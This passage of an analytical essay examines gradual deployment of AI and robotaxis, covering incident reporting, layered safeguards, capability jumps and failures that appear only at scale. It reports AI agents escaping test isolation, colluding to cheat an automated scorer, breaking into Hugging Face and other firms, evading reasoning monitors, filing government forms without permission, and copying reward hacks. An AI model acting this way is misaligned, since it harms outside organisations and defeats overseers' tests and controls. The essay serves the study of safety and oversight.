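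The researchers judged the ten cases themselves, and so small a sample cannot show how many incidents the laws will miss. But the comparison with other industries is convincing without statistics. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses, which aviation authorities routinely investigate. European financial firms must add up computer failures that share a cause and report them together, while AI rules generally treat each incident separately. A fault that first causes a dozen harmless failures, as Waymo's did in closed freeway lanes, could therefore go unreported until one kills someone.

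*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October, and none were processed. California and the EU probably would not have required a report because no one was hurt, but a regulator would want to know that an agent had filed official forms without permission.

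The White House responded by telling AI companies to report and fix such incidents, calling this a national security obligation, but it named no penalty. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) describes the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. A week later, the government's AI task force began planning a system to alert officials early to breaches, hacks and other problems, and warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

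Incident reporting can teach safety lessons and hold companies responsible, but these aims can conflict. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few systems achieve both. People who expect a fine keep quiet about near misses. The FAA has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. One study estimated that the agency received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. AI regulators could similarly require reports of serious harm and offer a separate, protected channel for everything else.

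### Do layers of safeguards make up for weak rules?

Bengio and colleagues accept that every current safeguard has flaws, but argue that combining several can give much stronger protection. They compare this to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together stop many infections that any one of them would miss. For a model, the safeguards might be safety training, input and output filters, limits on what the model can access, staged release and monitoring. The law adds a few more, such as incident reports and the power to withdraw a model.

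If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, together they miss only one in 1,000. But if 2% of dangerous actions defeat all three for the same reason, and each safeguard still misses 10% overall, together they miss about one in 50, which is 20 times as many. A shared weakness is quite likely when the safeguards are themselves language models, perhaps trained on similar data, or when one company runs all of them under the same deadline. Combining different kinds of safeguards is safer. For example, an agent that lacks the password to an account cannot use that account to damage a system, even if its monitor misses the attempt.

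Layering therefore protects well against many ordinary malfunctions of a released model, provided that at least one layer does not depend on AI. It protects less well against faults that appear before release. Staged access does not help then, because nobody outside the company has access yet and no customers can complain. The only remaining layers are the company's own isolation and monitoring of the model. In 2026, models from several companies got past such isolation during tests and broke into real organisations' systems.

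The law is also least clear about the stage before release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the 2026 break-ins beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a company sets out to do outside a laboratory or simulation. These companies believed they were running simulations, so the exception may not apply even though their tests reached strangers' servers. The Commission can reply that the Code of Practice calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on the market at the time of the test.

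Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, so a decision may eventually settle the point. SB 53 requires a little more than the AI Act would if the exemption applies, since developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send California a summary, but it still leaves the testing to them. Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly, because government evaluators would test a model before the company could use it even internally.

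## Can a new model's abilities outrun the tests?

A rollout is gradual only if each version of a system resembles the one before it. When Waymo opens in a new city, most of its software has already driven millions of miles elsewhere, so its earlier record is some evidence of how safely it will drive there. A new general-purpose model may be able to do things its predecessor could not do at all. Releasing such a model to only a hundred people limits exposure but still introduces a large jump in ability, and the tests required before each stage of release may have been designed for a weaker model.

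A new model's abilities could outrun the tests by appearing suddenly, with no sign of them in earlier models, or by improving steadily but faster than people can design and run tests. The evidence for unpredictable leaps has weakened since researchers first reported them, while the evidence that testers are falling behind has become much stronger.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then the score rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this suddenly, testing today's model reveals little about what the next one can do.

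In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the tests. A model adding two numbers, for example, got no credit unless every digit was right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose steadily with model size. They also found that some scores of zero came from tests too short to catch rare successes, much as a short safety trial can miss a rare fault.

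The same effect applies to agents. Suppose an agent's task takes 50 steps, and one mistake ends the attempt.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes, but it still nearly always fails a task with dozens of steps. At 99%, it succeeds more often than not. Testers can foresee this jump by measuring accuracy on single steps, but not by counting only completed tasks.

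Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore largely right about prediction, but their argument is less reassuring about harm. An intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps in an attack has still not broken in, so a model's test scores can improve smoothly while the harm it can do to a server's owner rises abruptly. Giving partial credit also helps only with abilities that someone has thought to measure.

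### Smooth progress, larger steps

Recent progress looks fairly smooth but faster than before. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. That length used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for models released in 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, but cautions that these are coding tasks, which developers work especially hard to improve at. For a developer that releases a model every six months, the task length would grow 3.3 times with each release at the newer rate, compared with 1.8 times at the older one.

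Gradual progress inside a company can also look like a sudden jump to outsiders, because staff see every version of a model while outsiders see only the ones the company releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest an unchanged pace with a single jump, at Claude Mythos. When the company's internal models are included, the jump becomes part of a steady acceleration.

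Testers are also running out of hard enough tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. On one benchmark, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. Once models score near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

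### How far ahead was Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described its hacking skills as a leap. These skills matter for accidents as well as crime, because a model that can break into computer systems can do so without anyone wanting it to.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim in June against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted the models' scores against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

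Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. A security startup reported that small open models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

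Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. This is the pattern in the table above, where modest gains on each step produce a large gain on the whole task.

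The jump followed a notable advance in February by Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was roughly on trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models, but had still crossed into dangerous territory. Steady improvement can still take a model past the point where it becomes dangerous.

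Outsiders nearly misjudged the jump, partly because some of the first evaluations used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version that companies received in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks used for that comparison were also near the maximum, which hid the difference until researchers published harder benchmarks. A company or regulator that relied on those first results would have received a stronger model than the one it approved.

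### What the limited release achieved

Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before a wider release. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that Mythos and similar models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Some of the increase probably came from higher spending, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them at that scale. Whether the model or the spending caused the increase hardly matters for judging the delay, because defenders still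 found a lot of flaws before the public could use the model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Nine weeks is enough time to fix a web browser, but it is short for a hospital or waterworks with old equipment that is hard to update, and most such organisations were not in the programme. Users who never install a fix also remain exposed after the flaw is recorded.

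Anthropic also could not keep the ability scarce for long. If the trend had continued, ordinary leading models would have matched Mythos Preview around November. A developer that withholds a model on its own can gain some months for everyone else, but it cannot stop rivals from catching up.

Project Glasswing was also designed around a danger Anthropic already knew about, strangers using the model to attack software. It was not designed to find out what a model would do by itself when a task went wrong, and such behavior caused the break-ins described below.

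### Less time for each test

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the company apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. METR was confident that extra computing power for training did not explain the change, and thought most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

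METR had unusually good access, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate of a twofold acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Performance may also have improved faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work. Some acceleration seems very likely, but the factor of two is much less certain.

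If the factor is right, a company that keeps its release schedule will find that each new model differs from the last by twice as much. It could keep the steps the same size by releasing models twice as often, but that would halve the time to test each one. To keep both the old step size and the old testing time, it would have to slow development down or test several models at once.

Some tests can't be sped up. The Swedish breast-screening trial had to follow women for up to two years to count the cancers that screening missed. At the new pace, models advance as much during a two-year follow-up as they used to in four years.

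AI can also speed up testing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers' work about tenfold, because experiments still need computing power and good ideas become harder to find. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, and safety researchers there can presumably use the same models. When the company later searched 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of trouble, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, which were too many for any human team to read. But an AI tester that shares the weaknesses of the model under test can miss the same things, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents.

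Faster progress also makes it harder to notice in time that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration. Specialists also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

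### The break-in at Hugging Face

Closed tests can cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an unpaid investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out for OpenAI. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

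The trouble apparently began when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but judged that the automatic scorer might detect it and fail them. The most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to more computers.

Greenblatt and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The incident therefore looks like an accident, in which the agents persistently pursued a narrow goal and nobody stopped them. The investigation did not cover why OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop them for days, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards in training since May, which was something of an early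 warning.

### Four more incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records and soon found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the evidence suggested a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
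| Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs | it recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | broke into a company's systems after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | it stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

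All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They were also given no limits on which systems they could attack. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

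Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the first three incidents more to the setup than to the models. It describes them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make models behave as people intend. By September, Anthropic's researchers had changed their minds. They re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. This made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The internal research model's better behaviour may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

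Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It had seen milder versions of both faults before, but admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Those checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real. The researchers also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitors to classify the attack as simulated too.

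Anthropic believes better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but isolation is not a complete solution. OpenAI's agents got out of their environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In another incident, which AISI reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such access puts people outside the test at risk, but a fully sealed test is less realistic and so reveals less about how the model would behave in the world.

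According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents of models misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

### When a model suspects a test

A passed test is weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly common. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this, because that reasoning can be incomplete. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

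The Mythos 5 attack shows that such suspicion can also be dangerous outside tests. The model mistook the real world for a test and treated real victims as part of the exercise. A model trained to behave well only when the stakes seem real could therefore still cause serious harm, even if every test were perfectly convincing.

### Did small steps still help?

Supporters of gradual deployment can point out that much of this went better than it might have. Mythos Preview was only months ahead of trend, and earlier models had given some warning of where hacking skills were heading. GPT-5.5, also ahead of trend, went on general release without a catastrophe. Defenders had nine weeks to use Mythos-class abilities before the public got them. The break-ins harmed the organisations involved, but nobody has reported any deaths.

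Developers also learned from the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on the day the search began. It has since added tests for the faults it found. In the simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a substantial improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a model with free access to the internet. Anthropic also found that its newest live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the safeguards on the publicly released Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The released product was therefore safer for ordinary users than the bare model that the testers used.

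This is a good argument for taking small steps, but the benefits depend on someone examining the results of each step before the next. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, a break-in, happened in January 2026. The company released the finished Opus 4.6 in February, and nobody noticed the break-in until August.

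## Which failures appear only at scale?

Some failures cannot happen in a small deployment, however long it lasts and however carefully people study it. One robotaxi that stops at a junction delays a few drivers, but several hundred that stop at the same moment can keep ambulances out of a whole district. Many copies of a system can fail together from a shared cause, or a surge of requests can overwhelm the people who back them up. Automated systems can also trigger one another, and people can come to depend on a system so heavily that an ordinary fault becomes dangerous.

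### One cause, many copies

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down once every 1,000 days on average. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car stops each day and a tow truck collects it. If they all have a single cause, such as a lost connection to the company's servers, the whole fleet stops at once every 1,000 days on average. The failure rate per car is the same in both cases, so a regulator who sees only that rate can't tell the two fleets apart.

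A 100-day pilot with 20 cars would probably make the second fleet look safer. There would be about two independent breakdowns during the pilot, but a 90% chance that the shared failure would not occur. Even if it did, 20 stopped cars would be a nuisance, and the pilot would not show how 1,000 stopped cars affect a city.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a failure of this kind in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars stopped in the road, according to a traffic officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026), and police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and a safety routine then made them stop where they were. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to FintecDaily's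 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published the cause after it restarted the service in some outlying districts in August.

If that account is right, the precaution of stopping when a car loses contact caused the danger. Stopping is reasonable for one car, but a hundred cars stopped on ring roads after dark endanger everyone behind them.

### When every car asks for help

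A robotaxi that is unsure what to do can request help from a remote assistant, a person who looks at the scene and advises the car. Suppose each car requests help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes. A fleet of 1,000 cars then makes 100 requests an hour, which keep about three assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, ten assistants are enough more than 99.9% of the time. But if something makes every car request help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 assistants.

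| Cars | Assistants busy on average | Assistants needed if every car asks within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 600 |

The surge requires 60 times the usual number of assistants, whatever the size of the fleet. But in a pilot of 20 cars that means four people, and a few engineers could answer the requests from their desks, so the pilot would pass without anyone noticing a problem.

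With only ten assistants, 1,000 requests would take 200 minutes to clear, and the cars might run into the same problem at the next junction. If each car needed help again after ten minutes of driving, it would be stopped for about 190 of every 200 minutes, and the queue would not clear until the problem ended.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 23 per 1,000 cars, more than enough for the ordinary load in the example but far too few for the surge. Outsiders can't calculate the margin because they don't know how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose this. It also found no federal standards for remote assistance.

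### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and waited until someone answered.

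This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual level, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities commission (2026). Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to go on without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff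 called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These sources mention no deaths, but a 40-minute delay would kill a patient whose heart had stopped.

Koopman, the driverless-car researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads rescuers need.

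The jam itself probably made matters worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before another could move. That is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith also suspects that companies in this industry are poor at sorting requests when there are too many to answer, though he was speculating about the cause in this case.

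Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. With a small fleet, they were almost no burden and may have prevented some collisions. Nobody had revised them for a fleet of about 1,000 cars in one city. Gradual deployment is supposed to carry lessons forward from each step, but here it also carried forward a practice that had become dangerous.

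Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets its cars cross dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Both changes should help in the next blackout, though cars that check less often may occasionally cross when they shouldn't, and Waymo has published no figures on this. The changes do little about surges with other causes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that at a city hearing in March, the company could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

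The next jam, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. According to KQED, more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks.

Several more Waymo robotaxis stalled on flooded streets on 18 November (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo said it had tracked the storm and taken cars off the road before it paused the service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). That is roughly what Koopman had recommended, and it suggests that Waymo had learned something general from the blackout as well as how to handle dark signals.

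### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can also cause a disaster together even when each one does what its owner intended. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved were mostly simple by today's standards. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

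At 2:32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of stock-index futures, 75,000 contracts that rise and fall with the market. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

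A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares, where many automated trading systems had shut down because prices were moving so strangely, leaving almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' value moments earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

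The futures exchange disputed that the fund's program was to blame for the crash, and prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed. Whichever explanation is right, testing one program alone would not have predicted the crash. Selling 9% of recent volume is harmless if that volume comes from people who want the contracts. The fault appeared only when other programs reacted to the selling and created more volume.

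Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, had existed since the crash of 1987, but the market did not fall far enough to trigger them in the flash crash of May 2010. In June 2010 regulators added a five-minute pause in trading of a large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with a moving band of permitted prices for each share, and lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall. In March 2020 the market-wide breakers halted trading four times, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

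Circuit breakers can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares in it were paused, so some funds sold for much less than the value of their holdings.

### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents that share their work can influence one another much more directly than trading programs do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty, or it could cheat by returning whatever answer the test expected.

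Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still copied the approach. Behavior varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

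Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which could explain this gap, but the experiments that changed only what agents saw also suggest that seeing others cheat makes agents more likely to cheat.

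Large numbers alone did not cause the cheating. In separate teams of 256 agents with an empty record, only two of the 159 agents tested cheated. Cheating depended on contact with a cheat, and it spread even in teams of 4 and 16. A developer could therefore find this weakness by testing a handful of connected agents, but might never find it by testing one agent at a time, even over millions of tasks.

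Warnings helped if they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting agents warn one another before then.

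The network experiments used one model and a planted cheater. When the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the results don't suggest that a single cheat permanently corrupts a network. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also exchanged methods on a shared message board, which shows that agents share methods outside artificial programming problems too.

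### When everyone relies on the same system

A system can also become more dangerous because people trust it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed employers who can rank applicants with their own judgement or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than any one employer, so each has good reason to switch. But if they all switch, they all make the same mistakes, and a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates is underrated everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the employers can end up with worse staff overall than before the algorithm existed, even though a pilot with one employer would show only an improvement.

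Buying AI models from different suppliers may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two hospitals using competing chatbots could therefore give the same bad advice.

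People's skills may also fade when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, the doctors are a weaker backup than when the hospital approved the system, and a trial of a few weeks would probably have been too short to detect the decline.

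Dependence slows any withdrawal and is most dangerous in an emergency. Waymo was right to suspend its service during the blackout, because its cars were in the way and most people had another way home. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. If many households gave up their cars for robotaxis, suspending the service during a wildfire would clear the roads but could leave people unable to escape.

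### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, whatever their operators do. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene.

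Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Pumps that fed water to the cooling system stopped, and the backup pumps didn't help because someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear shut. Operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. None of these failures would have been serious alone, and the operators could not see how they were interacting. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make this worse, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

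The theory explains well why a gradual rollout can mislead. A fleet of 20 robotaxis is loosely coupled, because other traffic can drive around a stopped car and an assistant is soon available. In a fleet of 1,000, the cars compete for the same assistants and block the same streets, so one delay causes others. Because coupling tightens as the fleet grows, we learn little from the early steps of a rollout about how the later system will behave.

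Perrow had argued that tight coupling calls for strict central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot to improvise, and that no organisation can do both. Researchers at Berkeley responded by studying organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few disasters, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and PG&E's power grid. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in 1991 that these organisations did both. Carrier crews followed rank and procedure in routine work, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. The crews also trained constantly, kept spare staff and reported their own mistakes.

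Neither side has clearly won. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental detonation, but he found so many close calls, and so much concealment of them, that he sided mostly with Perrow. But Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so even a long safe record cannot refute it. His main example, Three Mile Island, also looks less inevitable in hindsight, because a relief valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977 and the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

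The organisations that did well in the Berkeley studies accepted spare capacity as a permanent cost. This is hard for AI companies to copy, because ten assistants for 1,000 cars look efficient on almost every day of the year, and a company will pay for 50 only if it firmly believes that rare events justify the expense.

### What would help

Stress tests at full load are probably the cheapest remedy. Waymo can find out how its staff cope with 800 requests at once by sending them simulated ones when demand is low, without waiting for a blackout. The drill also covers unforeseen causes, because the queue is much the same whether a blackout, smoke or a parade causes it. San Francisco's mayor has asked the state to require proof that fleets are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic, according to KQED. Developers of AI agents could run a similar test by connecting a few dozen copies, including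 one set up to misbehave, and watching whether the others follow it.

Drills miss interactions that nobody simulates. Financial markets, for example, contain thousands of programs whose owners keep them secret, so no exchange can test how they all behave together.

Diverse systems limit how many copies one fault can affect. If five companies each run 200 cars in a city, a bad update at one stops 200 cars instead of 1,000. But a power cut affects all five, and systems built separately often share weaknesses. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

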